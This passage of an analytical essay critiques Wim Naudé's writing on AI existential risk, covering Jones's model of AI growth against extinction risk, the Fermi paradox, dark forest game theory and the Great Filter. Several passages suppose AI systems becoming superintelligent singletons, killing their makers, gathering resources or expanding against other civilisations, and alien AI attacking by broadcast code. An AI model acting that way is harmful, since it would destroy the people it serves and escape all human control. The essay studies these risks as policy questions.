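His remedy, to ignore very small probabilities, is older than Daniel Bernoulli's theory of utility. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* traces it to Nicolaus Bernoulli, who proposed it in 1714 for the St Petersburg game, and reports that the philosopher Bradley Monton defended a version in 2019. The remedy deals with the mugger, but the size of a probability depends on how finely one describes the outcome. A 10% risk of extinction can be divided into a vast number of detailed scenarios, each with a tiny probability, and an agent that ignored each of them would ignore the whole risk.

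Many estimates of the risk from AI are far above 10⁻²⁰. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, found that between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. These are guesses, and Naudé could reject them as far too high. But people insure against risks of 10%. With about eight billion people alive, a 10% chance of extinction amounts to 800 million expected deaths, not counting future lives.

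A defender of Naudé could answer that the tiny number is how much any one action changes the risk. A donation, for example, may lower it from 10% to slightly under 10%. That is true, but one vote or one household's carbon emissions also make only a tiny difference. An action should be judged by how much it reduces the risk relative to its cost. If a programme costing $1 billion cut the risk by a hundredth of a percentage point, it would save 800,000 present lives in expectation, at $1,250 each. Whether any programme can do this is an open empirical question, and asking it does not require Pascalian reasoning.

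High estimates of the risk weaken Bostrom's argument, though. If the risk stayed at 10% every decade, humanity could expect to last about another century, and the 10⁴⁰ lives would almost certainly never exist. Someone who believes the danger is large and persistent still has good reason to reduce it, but little reason to expect that doing so would save an astronomical number of lives.

### Longtermism and Africa

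Naudé made his case against longtermism at greater length in the *Daily Maverick* in December 2022, soon after the arrest of Sam Bankman-Fried, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who had given millions to promote the idea. He presents longtermism as the creed of technology billionaires who want an aligned AGI partly because it might make them immortal or resurrect them later. He fears that longtermists will divert money from development aid, and quotes one who wrote that saving a life in a rich country is "substantially more important" than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal. He wants to keep longtermists from capturing policy at the United Nations and the African Union, and urges African governments not to get caught up in AI hype.

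The worry about aid is reasonable, since budgets are limited. The account of motives is weaker, and wouldn't refute the argument even if it were right. Naudé also defines longtermism as the demand to eliminate any existential risk "at all costs", which is much stronger than giving the far future great weight. He attacks Bostrom's estimate that every century of delay in colonising our supercluster loses about 10³⁸ potential lives in the article, but two months later he listed it among the forces that drive civilisations to expand.

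The article takes its economics from Andrea Baranzini and François Bourguignon's *Is Sustainable Growth Optimal?* (1995). According to Naudé, aversion to existential risk in their growth model is linked to a society's level of development, so such risks are a concern of rich countries and rich elites. He takes this to confirm that longtermism serves the rich. But a model in which poor societies accept more risk for the sake of growth describes how poverty affects their choices. It does not show that the risk is small, and an AI catastrophe that began in California would also kill people in Johannesburg.

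### Growth against extinction

That 1995 model is also evidence against Naudé's claim that economists had neglected existential risk. He overstated their neglect of the singularity, since Nordhaus had published on it in a leading journal and Trammell and Korinek already had a literature to review. He was closer to the truth on extinction. Noy and Noy (2022), in *The Short-Termism of 'Hard' Economics*, independently made the same complaint a month after his paper. They blame a preference for mathematical precision and clean causal evidence, which leaves little room for speculative or interdisciplinary work. Jakub Growiec, an economist who writes about advanced AI, likewise says from experience that reviewers "hate unfamiliar setups" and editors play it safe.

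An early step towards filling the gap was taken by Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*. Society chooses how many years, T, to run an AI that raises consumption by a rate g each year and carries a yearly risk δ of ending humanity. It then has consumption c = c₀e^(gT) if it survives, which it does with probability e^(−δT). Maximising expected utility gives a simple rule, which is to run the AI until

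u(c)/(u′(c)·c) = g/δ

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and a person consumes about $40,000 a year, so the left side is roughly 6. Jones sets g at 10% and δ at 1%, and admits that the values for the risk are made up. The right side is then 10, so society should run the AI until the value of life rises from 6 to 10.

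How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With logarithmic utility, consumption must rise 55-fold, which takes 40 years and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. Jones sets the utility of death at zero, and on that scale utility is 6 today and 10 after the boom. A two-in-three chance of 10 is worth about 6.7, which is more than today's 6. With a risk aversion of 2, utility is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption and equals 1 today. Utility still starts at 6 but can never exceed 7, so the same gamble is worth only about 4.7. In this case society should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a 4% risk of extinction. Even a singularity with infinite consumption would then justify at most a one-in-seven chance of extinction.

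The number of people and the discount rate both cancel out of the rule. Caution in this model therefore comes from the ordinary expected utility that Naudé recommends and does not depend on longtermism. The one large exception is when AI also cures diseases and lengthens lives. People then gain extra years of life, which is also what extinction would take from them, and Jones finds that they may accept large risks even when risk aversion is high.

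Jones also supports the formal point Naudé took from Baranzini and Bourguignon. People with low consumption gain more utility from growth, so they would accept bigger risks to get it. This makes the politics harder, because rich and poor countries could disagree about the same AI without either being mistaken.

In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones compares the danger from AI with Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in the face of a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Standard estimates of the value of life also support spending on AI safety. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, or two and a half years of consumption. Jones concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year can be justified even without counting future generations, although the answer depends on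 how well the spending works. In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Danial Lashkari of the New York Fed calls the paper "admirably bold" and concludes that economists should not abandon important problems for lack of data.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by Growiec and Klaus Prettner, compares scenarios from extinction to abundance and finds that even a low probability of catastrophe justifies large investments in AI safety. In some of its cases, people would rationally prefer not to develop the technology at all.

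In May 2026, Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian minister, used part of his Giblin Lecture, published by the Australian Treasury (2026), to explain why economists neglect human extinction. He said their tools suit marginal changes and risks that can be priced, and extinction is neither. He still wanted to keep cost–benefit analysis, even where nobody can specify the probabilities, because without it there is no disciplined way to account for the size of the loss. Jones's model shows how much those probabilities matter. The society with logarithmic utility should run the AI for 40 years if the yearly risk is 1%, but switch it off at once if the risk is 2%.

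## The dark forest and extraterrestrial AI

All of these models concern an AI that humans build, but Naudé's February 2023 paper also considers one built by extraterrestrials. Even if developers solve the alignment problem on Earth, he argues, an AI from another planetary system could still destroy humanity, and we would have no obvious way to align it. He thinks scholars have neglected this danger, and notes that Toby Ord's 2020 survey of existential risks dismisses it in one paragraph. However, *Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence* had already classified the ways in which aliens could endanger humanity. It rates the risks from the most discussed ones, an invasion and messages that attract hostile aliens, as minuscule.

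### Is anybody there?

In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues where everybody was. Self-copying probes travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could cross the Milky Way in about 500,000 years, and the universe is 13.8 billion years old. Yet astronomers have found no sign of extraterrestrial civilizations. This is the Fermi paradox, and Naudé reports more than 75 proposed explanations.

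Naudé calls the odds that humanity is alone "almost vanishingly small". He points out that the universe has roughly 7 × 10²⁰ rocky planets, so if intelligent life arose on only 1% of them, there would be billions of civilisations. But nobody knows whether 1% is close to the true figure. If the chance were one in 10²² per planet, the expected number of civilisations in the universe would be 0.07.

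Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, use a toy example to show how much this uncertainty matters. Nine factors multiply together to give the chance that a civilisation arises at a given star, and each could lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Setting each factor to its average of 0.1 gives one chance in a billion per star, or an expected 100 civilisations in a galaxy of 100 billion stars. The probability of an empty galaxy is then 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But if one draws each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time, because a few low draws make the product tiny.

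The real factors are far more uncertain, especially how easily life begins. Before taking the silence into account, Sandberg and colleagues put the chance that we are alone in the Milky Way at 52%. The silence raises it to between 53% and 99.6%, depending on which observations one counts. For the observable universe, the range is 39% to 85%. These figures rest on their judgement of the uncertainties. But even with every factor except the origin of life set to the most optimistic value in the literature, the chance that we are alone in the galaxy is 41%.

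This does not rule out the danger Naudé describes, since a 15% to 61% chance that intelligent life exists elsewhere would be high for an existential risk. But it removes his near-certainty, and most of that life would be too far away to matter for a very long time.

Naudé expects that if alien civilisations exist, any advanced one we meet will be an AI. He assumes that Earth is not special, so if AI here develops into a superintelligence and then a singleton, it probably does so elsewhere too. Some civilisations may have a head start of hundreds of millions of years. This is the more persuasive half of his case, because a civilisation that builds a superintelligence within a few centuries of inventing radio, and then lasts a million years, spends over 99% of that time with one. But every doubt about the path to superintelligence also applies to this argument, and we can't infer from it what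 goals an alien AI would have.

### The two games

Naudé turns to the dark forest, an idea named after a novel by Liu Cixin. It compares each civilisation to an armed hunter in a forest who shoots whoever he finds. The first premise, the chain of suspicion, is that no civilisation can be sure of another's intentions, because distance makes them hard to find out and limited resources give everyone a possible motive to attack. The second, the technology explosion, is that a civilisation that looks weak may soon overtake the one watching it. The watcher's information is also out of date, since an observer 1,000 light years away sees the Earth as it was in the eleventh century.

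Naudé models this as two small games, based on a 2020 paper by Yasser. In the first, Earth decides whether to broadcast a signal, unaware that an advanced civilisation lives at Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun. D is Earth's loss if the aliens destroy it, and b is the aliens' gain from removing a possible future enemy.

| Earth | Aliens | Earth's payoff | Aliens' payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
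| Broadcasts | Strike | −D | b |
| Broadcasts | Reply | 0 | 0 |
| Broadcasts | Stay silent | 0 | 0 |
| Stays silent | Broadcast or stay silent | 0 | 0 |

We can solve such a game by starting from the last move. If Earth broadcasts, the aliens get b by striking and 0 otherwise, so they strike. Earth therefore gets −D from broadcasting and 0 from silence, so it stays silent, whether D is 1 or infinite.

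In the second game, the aliens have received Earth's signal and move first. If they strike, they gain b and Earth loses D. If they hold back, Earth can strike them, which reverses the payoffs, or do nothing, which leaves both sides with 0. Since Earth would strike, the aliens strike first. They would strike even if they fully trusted Earth not to, because b is more than 0.

Both results follow from the payoffs alone, because Earth gains nothing from contact and the aliens lose nothing by striking. Neither result depends on the chain of suspicion.

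Suppose instead that peaceful contact gives Earth a utility of 10, an attack gives it −1,000, and p is the chance that whoever hears the signal attacks. Broadcasting then has an expected utility of 10(1 − p) − 1,000p, which is positive if p is below 10/1,010, or about 1%. Earth should therefore broadcast if p is one in a thousand but not if it is one in twenty, and the game provides no way to tell which is closer to the truth.

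If the loss is infinite, broadcasting is never worthwhile, however small p is. PBS Wisconsin's *Dark Forest* explains a similar decision tree, in which ignoring a civilisation and replying to it could both lead to an infinite loss, so the logical choice is always to destroy it. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of the search for alien technology, states the assumption more mildly, saying that annihilation outweighs any benefit from contact.

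But if the loss from an attack is infinite, expected utility cannot rank silence above broadcasting. Earth's radio and radar signals already leak into space, so silence also carries some chance of attack, and its expected loss is infinite too. An infinite loss also violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity condition, because nothing can offset even a tiny chance of it.

### Why a hunter might hold back

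The aliens' payoffs are just as incomplete. Naudé remarks that a strike might reveal the attacker's position, but his games leave out this risk. Suppose Earth, if left alone, has a one in a million chance of ever destroying the aliens, while striking Earth has a one in 100,000 chance of leading a stronger civilisation to destroy them. Striking is then ten times as dangerous as leaving Earth alone. The aliens' reason to strike also weakens the further ahead of us they are, because we threaten them less.

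Dam (2026), in *First Attack, Final Offensive*, studies this problem in general. Ten of the sixteen treatments of the strike-first question that Dam examined assume a known set of players, as Naudé's games do. In one of Dam's examples, a neighbour is certain to keep attacking. If nobody else is around, striking first gives an expected survival of 2.63 time steps out of three, compared with 1.91 for doing nothing. But an unseen third party might punish a civilisation that strikes and help one that holds back. Striking is sure to remain the better choice only if the chance that an unseen party intervenes is at most about 45%, or about 4% over a horizon of 200 later steps.

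These are worst-case limits. Above them, striking is still the better choice under some beliefs about third parties, and similar limits apply to arguments for cooperation. Dam's result therefore refutes the claim that a civilisation should always strike first, but it doesn't show that a civilisation should hold back.

Others are more hopeful. Jebari and Asker (2024), in *Saved by the Dark Forest*, argue that finding one civilisation nearby would suggest that many more exist unseen, and that something may be keeping them from attacking one another. *MAD with Aliens?* (2013) applies the lessons of the Cold War and concludes that deterrence would probably work even on irrationally aggressive civilisations. *Dark Forest Theory*, a formal treatment, finds that striking is also not worthwhile if defence is much easier than attack. There is no evidence for any of these mechanisms, but there is also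 none that a strike would be certain to succeed and involve no loss to the attacker.

In the Noahpinion post *the dark forest hypothesis is absurd*, the economist Noah Smith points out that the hypothesis depends on an unstated assumption that civilisations are naturally hidden. Naudé's other argument about aliens makes that assumption harder to defend.

### Expansion, grabby aliens and the Great Filter

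The galactic colonisation imperative is the idea that civilisations have reason to expand into space. A growing civilisation eventually runs short of resources on its own planet, and natural selection may favour civilisations that expand. Naudé adds Bostrom's moral argument about the lives lost by delaying colonisation. He also adds a motive of self-defence, since even a peaceful civilisation might settle its neighbourhood to stop a hostile one from getting there first. An alien AI might therefore want to take the Earth before humans spread into space.

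It is hard to see how the same AI could both settle a galaxy and stay hidden, since settlement would be conspicuous. Different civilisations could choose differently, though, and Naudé distinguishes quiet aliens from expanding ones.

If civilisations have such strong reasons to expand, it is more puzzling that none has arrived. Perhaps colonists spread unevenly and Earth lies in one of the gaps. Naudé also discusses the "grabby aliens" proposed by the economist Robin Hanson and colleagues, which expand and prevent new civilisations from arising in the space they occupy. Grabby aliens would explain why humanity seems to have appeared surprisingly early in the history of the universe, since little free space would be left for a civilisation like ours later on. Hanson estimated in 2020 that we should meet a grabby civilisation in around 500 million years.

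The Great Filter, another of Hanson's ideas, is a step that almost nothing gets past on the way from lifeless matter to a galactic civilisation. The number of colonising civilisations is N × p × q, where N is the number of suitable planets, p the chance that one of them produces a civilisation like ours, and q the chance that such a civilisation colonises its galaxy. N is enormous and we see no colonisers, so p or q must be tiny. The filter is behind us if p is tiny and ahead of us if q is, in which case Naudé suggests that it might be AI. Bostrom hopes that the search for alien life finds nothing, because even microbes on Mars would suggest that p is large and q is therefore small.

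On Sandberg and colleagues' analysis, the silence is only weak evidence that something is about to destroy us. The origin of life is by far the most uncertain factor, so its estimate changes most when the silence is taken into account. In their calculations, the median estimate for life arising on a suitable planet fell by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, while the median lifetime of a civilisation fell by a factor of about two at most.

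Naudé acknowledges that both arguments may project human habits onto machines. Evolution made people wary of rivals and hungry for territory, but it did not shape AIs in the same way, so they might prefer to collaborate or to avoid one another. They might also explore the galaxy with remote sensors and have no need to conquer anything. He could answer part of this with Omohundro's argument that almost any goal gives an AI reason to gather resources. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) makes a similar point against the view that a rational AI would stay at home. It argues that what is rational depends on the goal, and that an AI that wants to preserve life or knowledge may have good reason to expand quietly. This also means that expansion need not be hostile. The value of b in the games is a guess about the goals of an unknown mind, and Naudé does not return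 to this doubt when he draws his policy conclusions.

### The case for faster AI

Naudé wants humanity to develop AI faster, to keep the economy growing until we can build an AGI and expand into the galaxy, and to put more effort into solving the Fermi paradox. He suggests it may be wise to keep radio silence in the meantime.

More research on the Fermi paradox is easy to defend, since it costs little and might show whether the Great Filter is behind us. But by Naudé's own account it is not entirely safe. He thinks an alien AI might attack by broadcasting a "killer code" that takes over any computer that runs it, and such an attack can only reach a civilisation that is listening. *Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence* ranks this kind of attack among the biggest risks from aliens.

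The advice on growth is harder to reconcile with the advice to stay hidden. In the conclusion, Naudé urges humanity to become a rapidly expanding civilisation but also repeats a warning against looking like one.

Naudé's case for faster AI is that we may need it to detect alien civilisations and defend ourselves against them. He repeated this for a general audience in a January 2024 Daily Maverick article, *Predictors of AI doom may have too little imagination, not too much*. The article responds to the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, which warned of profound risks from AI and by then had more than 33,000 signatures. He wrote that halting AI might leave humanity "defenceless against the threat of an extraterrestrial AI", and that without an AGI nobody could bring humans back by "technological resurrection" if they died out. Thirteen months earlier, in the same newspaper,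 he had criticised the billionaires who fund longtermism for hoping for resurrection.

Naudé cites an estimate that the encounter is 500 million years away. Even if aliens were certain to attack at some random moment in that time, and only AI could save us, delaying AI by a century would add only 0.00002 percentage points to the risk of extinction, because a century is 0.00002% of 500 million years. If that century of caution lowered the risk from our own AI by one percentage point, the reduction would be 50,000 times as large as the added risk.

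Hurrying to develop AI would hardly help against a hidden neighbour that might strike at any time, a case Naudé could rightly say this estimate for grabby aliens doesn't cover. If the neighbour has a head start of 100 million years, developing AI a century sooner closes a millionth of the gap. Naudé writes in a footnote that with an AGI we would face "at least a small probability of survival". That may be a reason to build one eventually, but it doesn't show that we should build it soon, which is what he needs to show.

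The footnote also shows how close he has come to the reasoning he attacks. Nobody can estimate the chance that a hostile alien AI exists, can reach us, and would be stopped by an AI of ours, but it may be extremely small. The argument has force only because the stake is humanity's entire future, most of it millions of years away. In *The Future Economics of Artificial Intelligence* he called such reasoning Pascalian fanaticism, and the remedy he proposed in March 2023, to ignore very small probabilities, would probably rule out the advice in his February paper. He presents that paper as a thought experiment, which excuses a good deal. The newspaper article is harder to excuse, because it uses the thought experiment to argue against a pause that people were actually proposing.

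### The same silence, the opposite advice

In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024), the astronomer Michael Garrett starts from the same silence but recommends the opposite policy. He proposes that AI destroys most civilisations before they can settle a second planet, because AI advances much faster than space travel. A civilisation would then send out detectable signals for only 100 to 200 years. On optimistic assumptions about life and intelligence, about one such civilisation arises in the Milky Way every 100 years, so there would be only one or two at any time. Garrett concludes that the world urgently needs to regulate AI and become multiplanetary, but he admits that effective regulation may be impossible.

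If AI is the Great Filter, Naudé's advice to speed it up is terrible. But Garrett's explanation is incomplete, because a superintelligence that kills its makers may survive them, and Garrett himself says that machines would be especially well suited to spreading through the galaxy. AI can explain the silence only if it usually destroys itself as well, or stays quiet. The filter would also have to be extremely reliable, since Sandberg and colleagues point out that even if 99% of civilisations destroyed themselves, this would do little to resolve the paradox. Garrett's estimate also uses a single value for each factor, which is the practice Sandberg and colleagues blame for creating the paradox. There are good reasons to regulate AI, but the lack of signals from other civilisations adds little to them.

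Naudé's later work casts doubt on his advice to keep growing. In May 2023, three months after the alien paper, Naudé (2023) argued in *Melancholy Hues* that growth cannot continue indefinitely and that societal collapse is inevitable. He argued that neither green growth nor degrowth, a deliberate shrinking of the economy, would keep humanity within the planet's limits. He wanted societies to accept the collapse and manage it to reduce the harm, which might clear the way for "rebound growth" and a new kind of economy. Both papers reject degrowth, but on the later paper's view, the plan to keep growing until we reach the stars works only if we get there before the collapse or after the rebound.

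By March 2026 he had gone further. In *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, Naudé (2026) suggests that the Industrial Revolution may be the Great Filter, because the growth it set off will end in collapse. He warns specifically against the growth that AI might bring. If a superintelligence raised GDP growth to 35% a year and energy use grew as fast, the waste heat would boil the oceans in about 26 years. Naudé gives both this figure and 30 years, which follows from his intended assumption that energy use grows nine-tenths as fast as GDP. The economy would break down long before then, so the calculation is best read as a proof that such growth could not last on Earth. He also expects humanity to last no more than about 13,000 years, or 0.003% of the wait for Hanson's aliens.
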